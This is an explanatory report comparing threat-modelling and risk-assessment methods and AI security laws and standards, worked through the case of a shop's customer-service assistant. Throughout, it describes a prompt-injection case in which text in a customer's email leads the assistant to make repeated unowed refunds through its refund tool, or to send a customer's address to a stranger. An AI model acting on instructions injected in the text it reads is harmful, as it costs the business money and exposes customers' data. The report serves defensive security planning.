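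PASTA, short for Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis, also starts with objectives. Tony UcedaVélez and Marco Morana presented it in 2015 as an alternative to Microsoft's method, according to *PASTA Threat Modeling*, a chapter from a University of Wisconsin course. The first of its seven stages covers business objectives, legal obligations, risk appetite and the potential impact of an attack. In VerSprite's *What Is PASTA Threat Modeling?*, one of the inventors explains that too many threat models start with the technology and never connect to what the business could lose. Similarly, the shop's engineers knew how the refund tool behaved but had never seen the board's limit on fraud.

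The same inventor argues in VerSprite's *PASTA vs. Other Threat Modeling Methodologies* that finding a theoretical threat does not establish that it matters. A threat matters only if the system supports something the organisation values and a credible attacker has the intent or opportunity to target it. There must also be a usable weakness, a workable path from that weakness to the attacker's goal, and a meaningful impact if the attack succeeds.

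The shop's T6, in which a customer's email makes the assistant pay refunds the shop does not owe, could meet all of these conditions. T2, in which somebody edits the returns policy, may not, because the diagram has no arrow from a customer to the data store that holds the policy. Without a diagram, the board can say what the shop values, but not whether there is a weakness or a path. PASTA therefore starts with the business, but a team using it cannot tell which threats matter until it has studied the system.

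### How much assessment does it take to choose a system?

A company can quickly choose which systems to threat model. OWASP SAMM recommends sorting applications by risk with five to ten questions, such as whether the application processes financial data, faces the internet or involves private information. A company new to threat modelling then starts with the high-risk applications. The shop's assistant would be one of them, since the answer to all three questions is yes.

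Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, starts with a risk assessment of about 30 minutes, called the *Rapid Risk Assessment*. An analyst meets one or two people who know the service and asks what would happen if all its data became public, if the data were wrong or if the service were unavailable. Each outcome gets an impact rating. A story in the mainstream news counts as "maximum", one in the technical press as "high", and some emails and bug reports as "medium". If any impact is high or maximum, the analyst proposes a fuller threat model and a test by people who try to break in. The analyst steers the group away from discussing fixes, and a first meeting that needs more than an hour counts as a failure.

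The shop's assistant can look up any order. If everything it can reach became public, customers' names and addresses would be exposed, and the story might well make the mainstream news. After half an hour of thinking this through, the shop would have started a threat model without estimating how often anybody commits refund fraud.

Mozilla tells analysts not to spend much time on likelihood, which is hard to assess and easy to get lost in. The shop's experience supports this advice. Its first estimate of $1,500 a year was too low because nobody had studied the assistant's design. A manager who used that estimate to decide which systems deserved a threat model would have ranked the assistant near the bottom and left its design unstudied.

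IEC 62443-3-2, a standard for the control systems in factories, water treatment plants and similar sites, includes a more formal version of this quick look. ISAGCA, an industry alliance for the security of such systems, describes an initial and a detailed assessment in *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment According to ISA/IEC 62443-3-2*. In the initial assessment, engineers assume that an attack is certain (a likelihood of one) and consider only the worst consequence. They use the result to group equipment with similar security needs into zones and to find the areas that need closer study. According to ISAGCA's *Getting Started With Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, they also decide whether a detailed assessment is worthwhile by comparing this worst case with the risk the company will tolerate.

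The detailed assessment covers how attackers could get in, which vulnerabilities they could use and which defences are already in place. Most of this is threat modelling, even if it isn't called that. The engineers then estimate likelihood and compare the remaining risk with the company's limit again. Specialists disagree about how to estimate likelihood. Some leave it at one because there are too few reliable records of incidents, and rank risks by severity alone, much as Microsoft proposes for AI. Others make cautious estimates from the skill and access an attack requires.

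For the shop, the initial assessment would take a few minutes. Suppose an attacker can make the refund tool pay at will. At $200 a call, 30 calls would use up the $6,000 the board is prepared to lose in a year, so the tool needs closer study. But almost any system that touches money or personal data looks bad if you assume an attack will succeed. A bank that used this approach might send nearly all its systems on to the detailed stage, and would still have to decide which to study first.

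### Can one procedure do both?

Carmakers use a combined procedure called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), which is part of ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) lists seven activities: identifying assets, identifying threat scenarios, rating impact, analysing attack paths, rating how feasible each attack is, determining a risk value, and deciding what to do about the risk. In this list, rating impact comes between identifying threat scenarios and analysing attack paths. The standard as a whole does not prescribe a sequence for the topics in its overview (ISO/SAE, 2021).

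In *Cybersecurity Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment for Intelligent Connected Vehicles*, Xie and Wang (2026) apply the procedure to a car unlocked with a Bluetooth key. They draw a data flow diagram, check each asset against STRIDE and trace the possible attack paths. To alter the software in one of the car's controllers, an attacker could go through the diagnostic port, or take over the entertainment system through its USB socket and continue from there. If several paths lead to the same threat, the assessor uses the easiest one.

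The standard does not prescribe how to rate feasibility. Xie and Wang add up points for the time an attack takes and the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment. A total of 13 or less means the attack is highly feasible, and 25 or more means its feasibility is very low. The shop could score T6 directly from its attack path. An attacker might need less than a day, no inside knowledge and an ordinary computer, and could write to the shop at any hour, all of which score zero. If the attack takes somebody proficient rather than a beginner, the total would be three, so the attack would be highly feasible.

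This score measures how easy the attack is, not how often anyone will attempt it. A carmaker designing a new model has no record of attacks on it, so ease may be the best available guide to how likely one is. But the shop's board set its limit in dollars, and nobody can convert three points into a yearly loss.

A method for AI systems does end in money. Von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, built a tool called ThreatFinderAI that guides its user through seven steps:

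1. Define the business purpose, the most important asset and what must stay true of it, such as its confidentiality.
2. Draw the system, using symbols for AI components.
3. Let the software list the assets in the drawing.
4. Let it look up threats to those assets in catalogues, including ATLAS.
5. Choose the threats that apply.
6. Choose controls.
7. Estimate the losses that could still occur.

In the last step, an expert gives low and high estimates for the cost of each event and the number of events, and a level of confidence. The software then runs a Monte Carlo simulation with 100,000 draws.

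Von der Assen and colleagues tested the threat-finding steps with seven people who had no security background, using a healthcare platform that four experts had already threat-modelled. Four of the seven, including a pharmacist, found all the relevant threats. The group was small, and participants still had to discard less relevant suggestions.

They tried the whole method on a law firm that was considering using a language model to draft letters of objection. They estimated the risk of three events over ten years: fines over leaked data, lost customers, and a legal dispute over copyrighted text in a letter. They were 95% confident that there would be no more than one dispute, at a cost of 200,000 to 300,000 Swiss francs. But the simulation's "pessimistic" loss from disputes, which one run in five should exceed, was about 582,000 francs. That is almost twice the estimate for the most expensive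 dispute, so the simulation must have included two or more disputes far more often than the estimate did. They also describe the results as annual, though the inputs covered ten years.

Someone who saw only the final chart would miss both problems. Von der Assen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove such estimates correct, because there is too little data on AI risks. They value the method more for helping the firm discuss what it could bear.

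### How far do the answers really differ?

Teams that follow the UK guidance do some risk assessment before threat modelling, even though the guidance sounds like the clearest case for doing the threat model first. The tables in the UK government's *How to integrate Secure by Design into the government gate review* assign each security activity to a project phase. In "discovery", before there is anything to build, a team works out its risk appetite, lists its assets, judges their importance and obtains an assessment of likely attackers. To judge an asset's importance, the team describes the financial and reputational damage that would follow if an attacker compromised it, which is an estimate of impact and so half of a risk assessment. Threat modelling and the risk assessment itself begin in "alpha", when the team is trying out prototypes.

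Teams also look for some threats early. In Government Security Group's *Working out the project’s security risk appetite*, they name threats such as phishing and lost devices while still deciding which risks they will accept. Its sample statement, for a fictional grants service, lists unacceptable outcomes that a threat modeller could start from, including a grant paid into the wrong account.

The guidance is inconsistent about when the risk assessment starts. Government Security Group wants one "initially at the beginning of a project", but the phase tables don't include one in the discovery phase. The two can be reconciled only if deciding the risk appetite and valuing the assets count as the beginning of the assessment.

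Laid side by side, the approaches have much the same shape:

| Approach | Before the search for threats | During the search | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shostack | No formal assessment | The four questions | Estimates for hard or unavoidable cases |
| UK government | Risk appetite, value of assets, likely attackers | Threat modelling | Risk assessment |
| ISACA | Objectives, scope, map of the business | Threats to the business | Ranking and controls |
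| PASTA | Objectives, risk appetite, potential impact | Weaknesses and attack paths | Judgement of which threats matter |
| Mozilla | Half an hour on worst-case impact | Fuller threat model if the impact is high | Likelihood, in a separate process |
| IEC 62443-3-2 | Worst case, with an attack treated as certain | Ways in, vulnerabilities, existing controls | Likelihood, compared with the company's limit |
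| ISO/SAE 21434 | Assets | Threats and attack paths, with impact rated alongside | Feasibility, risk value, decision |
| Von der Assen and colleagues | Business purpose and key asset | Threats from catalogues | Simulated losses |

Apart from Shostack, everyone in the table looks at what the organisation values before searching for threats, and nobody tries to settle likelihood before that search. They disagree more about how long the early work should take and whether every threat needs an estimate afterwards. For a company the size of the shop, half an hour on the worst case is enough to choose a system. The threat model comes next, and then an estimate for any threat the engineers can't easily remove. The shop went wrong by treating its early figure as final and using it to accept the risk.

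### The second estimate for the shop

Suppose the service owner and the security lead redo the calculation with the threat model in front of them. Every input is an assumption, so they write down the reason for each one:

| Input | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in a year | 480,000 | Assumption: volume stays at today's level |
| Conversations that contain an attempt | 1 in 1,000, or 480 | Assumption: a guess |
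| Attempts that succeed | 1 in 4, or 120 | Assumption: a guess that nobody has tested |
| Refunds from each success | 5 | Assumption: the design allows repeats, but the number is a guess |
| Average refund | $150 | Assumption: the same as in frauds against human staff |
| **Expected yearly loss** | **$90,000** | 120 × 5 × $150 |

The new figure is 60 times the first estimate of $1,500 and 15 times the board's yearly limit.

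Only part of that increase comes from anything the shop has learned. The threat model showed how an email could lead to a payment, and that one attacker can collect refund after refund. Before the session, the service owner had counted each fraud as a single payment. The threat model did not show how many people will try, what share will succeed or how many refunds they will take before somebody notices. The expected loss would be $9,000 if attempts were ten times rarer, and $120,000 if each attacker asked for the full $200 each time.

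Even if the owner doesn't trust the $90,000 figure, the original reason for accepting the risk no longer holds. At $150 a fraud, 40 successes in a year would reach the board's limit of $6,000. At five refunds each, a success costs $750, and eight would reach the limit, or one in every 60,000 conversations. The security lead's earlier range of five to 200 frauds a year now means a loss of between $3,750 and $150,000, and the board's limit is near the bottom of that range.

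Some of the guesses are easier to improve than others. A tester can send several hundred attack emails to a copy of the system and count how many work, although a determined attacker may write better ones. Searching a sample of old emails for instructions to the assistant would give a minimum for the number of attempts. The number of refunds per successful attack depends partly on how quickly staff notice, and the shop has no alert to tell them.

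*Automotive Hardware Attacks* explains that, under the automotive standard, a carmaker that keeps a risk because of an assumption records its reasoning as a "cybersecurity claim", which it can then monitor. If the shop decided to accept the risk of refund fraud again, its claim might be that fewer than eight attacks a year will succeed. The shop would then reopen the decision after an eighth successful attack in a year, even if the register set a later date for the next review.

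### What should reopen each exercise?

The shop's register entry is due for review in twelve months, but the engineers could connect a new tool to the assistant next week. Recommended review intervals vary widely. The UK's Government Digital Service suggests that teams review a threat model every two months, usually for about 90 minutes, and consider running the sessions again every year. ISACA suggests quarterly reviews in one part of its paper and at least monthly ones in another. A fixed date helps catch changes that nobody noticed, but most reasons to repeat the work are events, such as connecting a new tool.

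Government Security Group lists both design changes and new threats to the service as reasons to repeat threat modelling. The Department for Education adds security incidents, and ISACA adds updates to an AI model and new sources of data. For the risk assessment, OWASP SAMM gives the example of a business decision to expose an internal application to the internet, which changes the risk even if nobody has rewritten the application.

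A team that redid its whole threat model and risk assessment after each small edit would soon stop doing so. The Central Digital and Data Office's *Evaluating the security impact of changes*, UK guidance for digital services, lets a team skip the full review if a change plainly has no security implications and the team records that decision. Changes to access rights, the handling of personal data or procedures that fraudsters could misuse need a thorough review. Checking each change matters more after launch, because the UK phase tables no longer schedule threat modelling or a risk assessment once a service is fully public.

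At the shop, the events might work out like this:

| Event | Threat model | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant gets a tool for changing delivery addresses | Reopen: attackers have a new path | Reopen once the team knows the path |
| The assistant starts reading product reviews | Reopen: strangers have a new way to put text in the prompt | Reopen: more people could try an attack |
| The supplier replaces the language model | Reopen: repeat the tests of controls that depend on the model | Reopen: the success rate may have changed |
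| Somebody publishes an email that tricks similar assistants | Reopen: check whether it works here | Reopen: expect more attempts |
| Staff discover a real fraud | Reopen: check whether it followed the known path | Reopen: replace a guess with a count |
| The number of conversations doubles | Leave | Reopen: the expected loss doubles |
| The board lowers its limit on fraud | Leave | Reopen: an accepted risk may now be too large |
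| The engineers reword the greeting in replies | Leave, with a note | Leave |

A model change is the easiest of these to miss. The engineers will know when they connect a new tool because they do it themselves, but the supplier can update the model without anyone at the shop touching the code. The shop needs to ask the supplier for notice of updates and make someone responsible for acting on it.

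## What do laws and standards ask for?

The shop has decided for itself when to do each exercise and when to repeat it, but other organisations have less choice because a law or a customer's contract requires one or both. Unlike a law, which binds everyone it covers, a standard binds only the organisations that adopt it or have to follow it under a law or contract. In a standard, "shall" usually marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so an organisation can conform without doing everything the standard mentions.

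### ETSI's standard for AI security

The European standards body ETSI adopted a security standard for AI, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it too. The third of its thirteen principles covers both threat modelling and risk management. According to Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, the standard was to be based on the UK government's voluntary code of practice.

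Most of the duties apply to "developers", who create or adapt an AI model or system, and "system operators", who run one. The shop is both, because its engineers built the assistant and its customer service department uses it. The company that supplies the language model is also a developer.

The standard requires that developers and operators "shall analyse threats and manage security risks to their systems". The next sentence uses the weaker "should" to recommend that threat modelling include regular reviews and cover attacks specific to AI. It gives three examples, which are data poisoning (planting harmful training data), model inversion (working out sensitive training data from a model's outputs) and membership inference (finding out whether a particular record was in the training data). All three involve training data, which the shop does not handle. Prompt injection appears in the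 standard's introduction but not among these examples, so a team that used them as a checklist would miss the shop's T6, in which a customer's email makes the assistant pay refunds the shop does not owe.

The duty is firmer when the system changes. If somebody adds or updates a setting at any stage of the system's life, ETSI requires a round of threat modelling and risk management to deal with whatever security risks the change creates. ETSI counts the model's standing instructions as part of its configuration, so even rewording a greeting seems to require this process. The shop could probably conform by recording that the new greeting creates no security risk. The UK's Secure by Design guidance allows something similar for small changes.

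A new version of the language model matters more than a new greeting, but for model updates ETSI mostly uses "should", which marks a recommendation rather than a requirement. It recommends that developers test a major update as if it were a new model and help operators evaluate changes, for example by giving them early access. The supplier could therefore conform to the standard without letting the shop try the new model first.

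If a developer finds a threat it cannot resolve, ETSI also requires it to tell operators "so they can threat model their systems". Prompt injection is an example, since nobody has a complete fix for it. Operators must then tell users, including consumers, and should describe the risk in detail, its possible impact and what to do about it.

The shop's customers have good reason to know that the assistant might send their address to a stranger (T4). However, a detailed description of T6 would give attackers instructions for taking the shop's money. ETSI makes no exception for information that would help an attacker, but it only recommends the detail, so the shop could describe T6 in general terms.

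Some of the standard's risk assessments come before any threat modelling. Before deciding to create an AI system, an organisation must assess the business need for it, the security risks and ways to reduce them. It must also assess the risks of any external component and of any permission the AI system receives on other systems. The refund tool gives the assistant that kind of permission, so the shop would have had to assess its risks before launch. Operators then choose controls by weighing considerations such as cost, in line with their "corporate risk tolerance".

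ETSI's definitions are less helpful. It defines risk assessment as "identifying, analysing and mitigating potential threats" to an AI system's security or functionality, and threat modelling as a process to "identify and address potential security threats" during design and development. Both definitions include dealing with threats, and neither mentions comparing the result with the level of risk the organisation will accept. The definition of threat modelling also covers only design and development, although the rule about new settings applies throughout the system's life.

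A separate guide from ETSI, published in May 2025 for an earlier version of the standard, gives optional examples of how to carry out each provision. It suggests recording the likelihood and severity of each threat in the threat model, and approving a deployment only when the threat model is complete. Small organisations can skip the formal approval and use ready-made templates in a free drawing tool instead. For a chatbot connected to other systems, the guide suggests listing every connection with its permissions and asking a security specialist what harm those connections could do. This would have quickly drawn the shop's attention to the refund tool.

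The guide also shows why a threat needs a separate rating for each system. It rates prompt injection hidden in a document as "high" for a chatbot that helps with recruitment, but "low" for one that summarises internal documents.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is law, but the two articles that matter most here cover only "high-risk" AI systems. These are systems for uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as identifying people remotely by their faces, and certain AI systems in products that EU safety law already covers. The shop's assistant is probably not one of them.

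The European Commission's *Article 9* gives the current text on risk management. A high-risk system needs a documented risk management system "planned and run throughout the entire lifecycle". It has four steps:

1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks from intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse.
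3. Evaluate any further risks that emerge from monitoring the system after its release.
4. Adopt measures to deal with the risks from the first step.

This is a risk assessment with a duty to act on the result. The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable", though Article 9 gives no figure and does not specify who decides. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must first reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls, and then provide information and training to the organisations that use the system. Ireland's Health and Safety Authority ranks workplace controls in a similar order. Providers must also test the system before release, against measures and thresholds they set in advance.

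The shop has been comparing losses with a limit set by its own board, but Article 9 is about harm to people. If the assistant were high-risk, Article 9 would cover the danger from the faulty kettle that the assistant called safe. It would cover the $90,000 a year in refund fraud only if the fraud also threatened somebody's health, safety or rights.

The European Commission's *Article 15*, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, covers attacks on high-risk systems. These systems must be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to change what they do or how well they work. Where appropriate, the technical measures must deal with poisoned training data, poisoned components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The measures must also suit "the relevant circumstances and the risks".

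Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not mention threat modelling, because it requires defences that suit the circumstances and leaves the method to the provider. A provider would find it hard to show this without studying how somebody might attack the system, but it could do that study under any name. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal shortcomings in these provisions, which they say had received little attention.

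Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment from July, sets the start dates for both at 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The reasons for the change included delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that will check compliance.

Under the amendment, if a high-risk system is already on the market when the duties start, they apply to it only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed significantly. A provider will therefore need to notice and record design changes for legal reasons as well as for its threat model.

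The provider of a high-risk system gives information about the system's risks to the organisations that use it. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documentation through the authority that supervises the market.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and Shostack's argument

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", which include connected devices and software. Under the text adopted in 2024, its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. The Act probably doesn't cover the shop's assistant, because the shop built it for its own use. A company that sold the same assistant as software for other shops to install would probably have to comply.

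Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers "shall undertake an assessment of the cybersecurity risks" of each product and take the result into account from planning through maintenance. The assessment must cover the product's intended purpose, foreseeable use and conditions of use, and how long it is likely to be used. It must also explain which of the Act's security requirements apply and how the manufacturer has met them.

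The manufacturer must update this assessment as appropriate during the product's support period, normally at least five years. The assessment is part of the technical documentation, which the manufacturer must keep for at least ten years and must give to a market surveillance authority on a reasoned request. These provisions give customers no equivalent right to see it.

Shostack argues on the Shostack + Friends Blog that the only way he can see to carry out this assessment and deal with planning and design is to create an "all up" threat model covering the whole product. He adds that to take the result into account during development, a manufacturer would also have to threat model individual features as it builds them.

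This is convincing as practical advice. The Act mentions the operating environment and the assets to protect, both of which belong in a threat model, and a manufacturer can't sensibly explain how it met a security requirement without knowing how the product works. The provisions on the assessment don't require a numerical likelihood, so a manufacturer could also satisfy them without the risk scores that Shostack dislikes.

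The Act requires manufacturers to assess risks but does not name threat modelling as the method, so reading it as requiring a threat model goes too far. A manufacturer could list its assets and their foreseeable uses, rate some familiar risks and explain how it met each requirement, without drawing a diagram or tracing an attack path. An authority might find that assessment too thin, but it would have to object to the contents, not to the lack of a threat model. A threat model alone would not be enough either, because the manufacturer must also explain how it met each requirement.

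The two EU laws also overlap. A high-risk AI system that is also a product with digital elements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15 if the manufacturer meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements and shows in its declaration of conformity that the system has the protection Article 15 requires. The cybersecurity assessment can form part of the AI Act risk assessment, so the manufacturer can keep one set of documents for both.

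### The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act also places legal duties on companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice published in July 2025, describes one voluntary way to meet them. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about five to fifteen companies would have these duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the chapter might indicate what other countries will come to expect.

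Companies that sign the code agree to write scenarios for each large-scale risk they identify, use the scenarios to model the risk with "state-of-the-art" methods, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in the assessment and for safeguards that may fail. If it is not, they must add safeguards and assess the risk again before going ahead.

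The code asks for both a path to harm and an estimate. Touzet and colleagues call the two tasks together risk modelling, but the code uses that term only for the first and treats estimation as a separate step. The estimate is easy to provide, because the code accepts a single word such as "moderate".

Before releasing the model, the company sends the EU's AI Office a report of its results. In it, the company must justify its decision that the risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. The shop's claim that fewer than eight refund attacks a year will succeed has the same purpose.

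A separate commitment covers theft and unauthorised release of the model. The company must set a "Security Goal" that names "the threat actors that their security mitigations are intended to protect against", including insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state, and then choose defences to match. Naming the attackers makes the goal easier to test, because defences that would stop a curious employee may fail against an organised criminal group. A company is exempt if anybody can already download a more capable model.

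This goal would do little for the shop because it protects the supplier's model from theft, whereas the attacker in T6 only has to send the model an email.

### Guidance from the United States and Singapore

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has promoted threat modelling for several years. It paid for the *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (2021), which MITRE and the Medical Device Innovation Consortium (MDIC) produced and which grew out of training courses led by Shostack. The playbook is a training resource. A disclaimer at the front states that it is not FDA guidance and that using it does not amount to compliance with the law.

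MITRE and MDIC argue that standard lists of security controls cannot cover all the ways people use medical devices, or show how a security fault could endanger a patient. In one of their invented examples, people at risk of a stroke wear an ankle monitor at night. It sends readings through a phone app to an online service, where a doctor can check them. The monitor cannot raise an alarm during a stroke, but somebody who altered its readings might still lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment.

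They treat threat modelling and security risk assessment as separate activities that a manufacturer has to connect, and devote a section to how the two relate. They say a good threat model describes how the device should work, the reasons for its design trade-offs, and the remaining threats and the protections against them. It can therefore support a risk assessment, but a manufacturer still has to decide whether the remaining danger to patients is acceptable.

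Singapore makes the same division with two guides for owners of critical infrastructure, neither of which is specific to AI. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Supplementary references* describes both. The risk assessment guide sets out what the agency expects of a risk assessment under the Cybersecurity Act 2018. The threat modelling guide supplements it with "a practical and systematic way" to identify threats for that assessment.

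NIST also splits its AI material across separate documents. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary. ETSI's guide recommends it to a chatbot team as a structure for defining objectives, assessing risks, choosing controls and monitoring the results. NIST also publishes a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, which ETSI lists as a reference for analysing threats. A team could follow the framework and read the catalogue without drawing a diagram of its own system. For threat modelling after a change of settings, ETSI's guide refers readers to NIST's draft guide to data-centric threat modelling.

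### What could a team leave out?

The four European documents differ in what they require and who sees the results:

| | ETSI standard | AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Cyber Resilience Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it | Law, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Law, from December 2027 | Voluntary way to meet legal duties |
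| **Who** | Developers and operators of AI systems | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Manufacturers of digital products | Companies with the most capable models |
| **Exercise** | Both | Risk management; no named threat model | Risk assessment; no named threat model | Scenarios, risk modelling and estimates |
| **When** | Before creating a system and when settings change | Throughout the system's life | From planning to the end of support | Before release, with later updates |
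| **Who sees the result** | Operators and users, for unresolved threats | Organisations using the system; authorities | Authorities, on request | The EU's AI Office |

Under the two laws, threat modelling is easier to leave out than risk assessment. Suppose a software company sells a version of the shop's assistant to other shops. In its assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act, the company lists the shops' money as an asset and fraud as a risk. It then says it has prevented unauthorised access to the refund tool, because the tool accepts requests only from the assistant software.

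All of this is true, but T6 still works because the attacker never uses the refund tool directly. The assistant makes the request with its own valid permission. A market surveillance authority that read the assessment would see an asset, a risk and a control that appear to match. It would learn about the repeated refunds only if somebody traced the path from the email to the payment, or tested it.

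An AI provider could similarly list hazards, rate them and declare the residual risks acceptable under Article 9 without looking for attack paths. Article 15 would still require the system to resist attacks, but the provider might not discover that the system failed to do so until somebody exploited one.

Under ETSI's standard, a team could more easily leave out the estimate. It could draw the system, list the threats, review them after every new setting and tell users about those it can't fix. Much of this would also count as risk assessment under ETSI's definition. The team would still have to choose controls in line with the organisation's risk tolerance, but it could meet that requirement on paper by writing "within tolerance" beside each threat. At the shop, the security lead could write those words beside T6 without having seen the board's limit.

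## What goes wrong when a risk register cannot be traced to the system?

A security lead who writes "within tolerance" beside T6 at least leaves the words next to a description of the attack. A risk register has less room. Suppose the service owner reopens the shop's entry on refund fraud after the second estimate, and a colleague who prepares the register for the board cuts it to one line:

| Risk ID | Risk | Rating | Risk owner | Status |
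|---|---|---|---|---|
| 014 | Prompt injection | Medium | Service owner | Open |

The board sees that a risk has a rating and an owner and moves on, but the engineers who have to address it can't tell which part of the assistant it concerns.

### How a vague entry leads to a wrong rating

The first problem arises when the engineers choose a control. Prompt injection causes both T4, in which the assistant sends a customer's address to a stranger, and T6, in which it pays refunds the shop does not owe. C1, the cap on total refunds per order, would prevent most of the loss from T6 but would not prevent T4. C4, which marks the customer's text as untrusted, would make both attacks less likely without preventing either. An engineer who sees only "prompt injection" in the register will probably pick C4, because it is the control that deals with prompts.

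A tester then checks the risk by sending the assistant 20 attack emails. None works, so the service owner lowers the rating to "low". But that result is weak evidence, because an email that fails once can work later. If the entry had named the refund tool, the tester could have called it directly, requested $200 on a $35 order and seen the refund go through.

If an engineer later raises the refund limit, they have no reason to open the register, because no entry mentions the limit. The service owner, who reads the register, has no reason to ask about the limit either. The rating stays the same, and nobody can tell whether it is still right because nobody recorded what it depended on.

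What the entry lacks is traceability, the ability to follow a record from a risk to the threats, components, controls and tests behind it, and back. The way back matters as much as the way there, because most design changes start with an engineer looking at a component, not with a manager looking at a risk. (The "Risk register" in the UK's example threat model has a different gap, with mitigations for every threat but no ratings.)

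### Seventeen assessments of critical infrastructure

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has counted gaps of this kind. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers 17 assessments of the risks AI poses to critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply. Nine federal agencies wrote them under an executive order of October 2023, which gave them 90 days. GAO's auditors checked each one for six activities that they had drawn from federal guidance:

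| Activity | Assessments that did it fully | What the others did |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | 2 did part of it |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | – |
| Identify risks, including threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact | 0 | 16 did part of it; 1 did none |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | None measured both likelihood and impact |
| Identify mitigations | 16 | 1 did none |
| Map mitigations to risks | 0 | 7 did part of it; 10 did none |

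Most of the assessments gave a level of impact, but only one gave a likelihood. One assessment described the risks of using AI to run networks and said there were several strategies for keeping those networks reliable, but named none. Another listed mitigations for attacks that use AI but did not link them to the specific attacks it described.

GAO says the links are missing partly because the agencies had not yet evaluated how large each risk was. But the agencies could have made the links without that evaluation, as the shop's engineers did when they matched C1 to T6 on a whiteboard before anybody had estimated the loss. The template that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gave the agencies explains more. It had sections for the method, the uses of AI and the mitigations, and nearly every agency filled those in. It did not ask for likelihood, the level of risk or a link between mitigations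 and risks, which are the three things the agencies left out.

DHS issued a better template in August 2024, which asks agencies to map mitigations to specific uses of AI, but GAO found that it still did not fully cover likelihood or the level of risk. DHS agreed to fix this and expected to finish by March 2025. In February 2026, GAO still listed the recommendation as open, with a new completion date of 31 March 2027. DHS said that a wider review of infrastructure policy had paused the related work.

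The auditors graded documents and did not look for harm resulting from a missing link. The assessments also cover whole sectors of the economy, so no agency could have named a component as precisely as the shop can. The count is better evidence about templates than about accidents. People tend to fill in the boxes they are given, so a register without a column for the component will probably not name one.

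### Which columns should a register have?

Recent proposals differ on what an AI risk register should contain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a register as a repository of risks, with their priorities, owners and mitigation plans. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), written for companies that develop the most capable models, adds the level of risk before and after mitigation and a set of indicators to monitor. It also suggests recording which controls the company must have in place once an indicator reaches a given level. These fields help a manager follow a risk over time, but an engineer could read them all without learning which part of the system to change.

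*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for AI agents, requires each risk in the register to originate in an element of the agent (a component, its design or a capability), involve a failure mode and lead to a hazard. The three failure modes are agent failure, outside manipulation, and a faulty tool or resource. For T6, the element would be the refund tool and the failure mode would be outside manipulation. "Prompt injection, medium" would not qualify as an entry because it names no element.

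The framework also suggests keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support. This is a sensible way to shorten a list of imagined dangers, but the shop should not apply it to flaws in its own design. Research papers won't report, for example, that the shop's refund tool doesn't add up earlier refunds.

A register can also record what should prompt a review. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (2026) includes a "Management Trigger" column in its sample register for an AI system that helps analysts search for intruders. One entry requires a review of an incoming feed of threat reports if the feed causes more false alarms than the target allows.

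*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the register document the scope and assumptions under which a team identified its risks, the methods it used, and each later change. If the shop's first entry had stated its method as "based on frauds against human staff", a reader would have known at once that nobody had studied the assistant. The paper gives this advice in one sentence and does not test it, because it catalogues unsolved problems rather than proposing solutions and leaves record-keeping as a topic for possible later work.

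They also point out that there is no standard way to list the parts of an AI system that come from different suppliers, or to say who is responsible where those parts meet. Adding a column to the register will not solve this. The shop can write "refund tool" in its register because its own engineers built it, but it knows much less about the language model.

### The refund risk, rewritten

With these columns, the shop's entry might read:

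| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk ID | 014 |
| Risk | The shop pays refunds it does not owe. Expected loss: $90,000 a year, against a limit of $6,000 |
| Threat | T6: text in a customer's email makes the assistant request refunds, one after another |
| Component | Refund tool; assistant software |
| Assumptions from the design | The tool pays up to $200 a call and does not add up refunds on an order |
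| Assumptions that are guesses | 480 attempts a year; 1 in 4 succeeds; five refunds of $150 from each success |
| Control | C1: the tool refuses to refund more than the price paid for the order (proposed, not yet built) |
| Test | Ask the tool for two $35 refunds on a $35 order. It must refuse the second |
| Risk owner | Service owner |
| Review trigger | Any change to the refund limit, the refund tool, the language model or the contents of the prompt; an eighth successful attack in a year |

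The refund tool would fail this test today, which is useful to know and takes a minute to find out.

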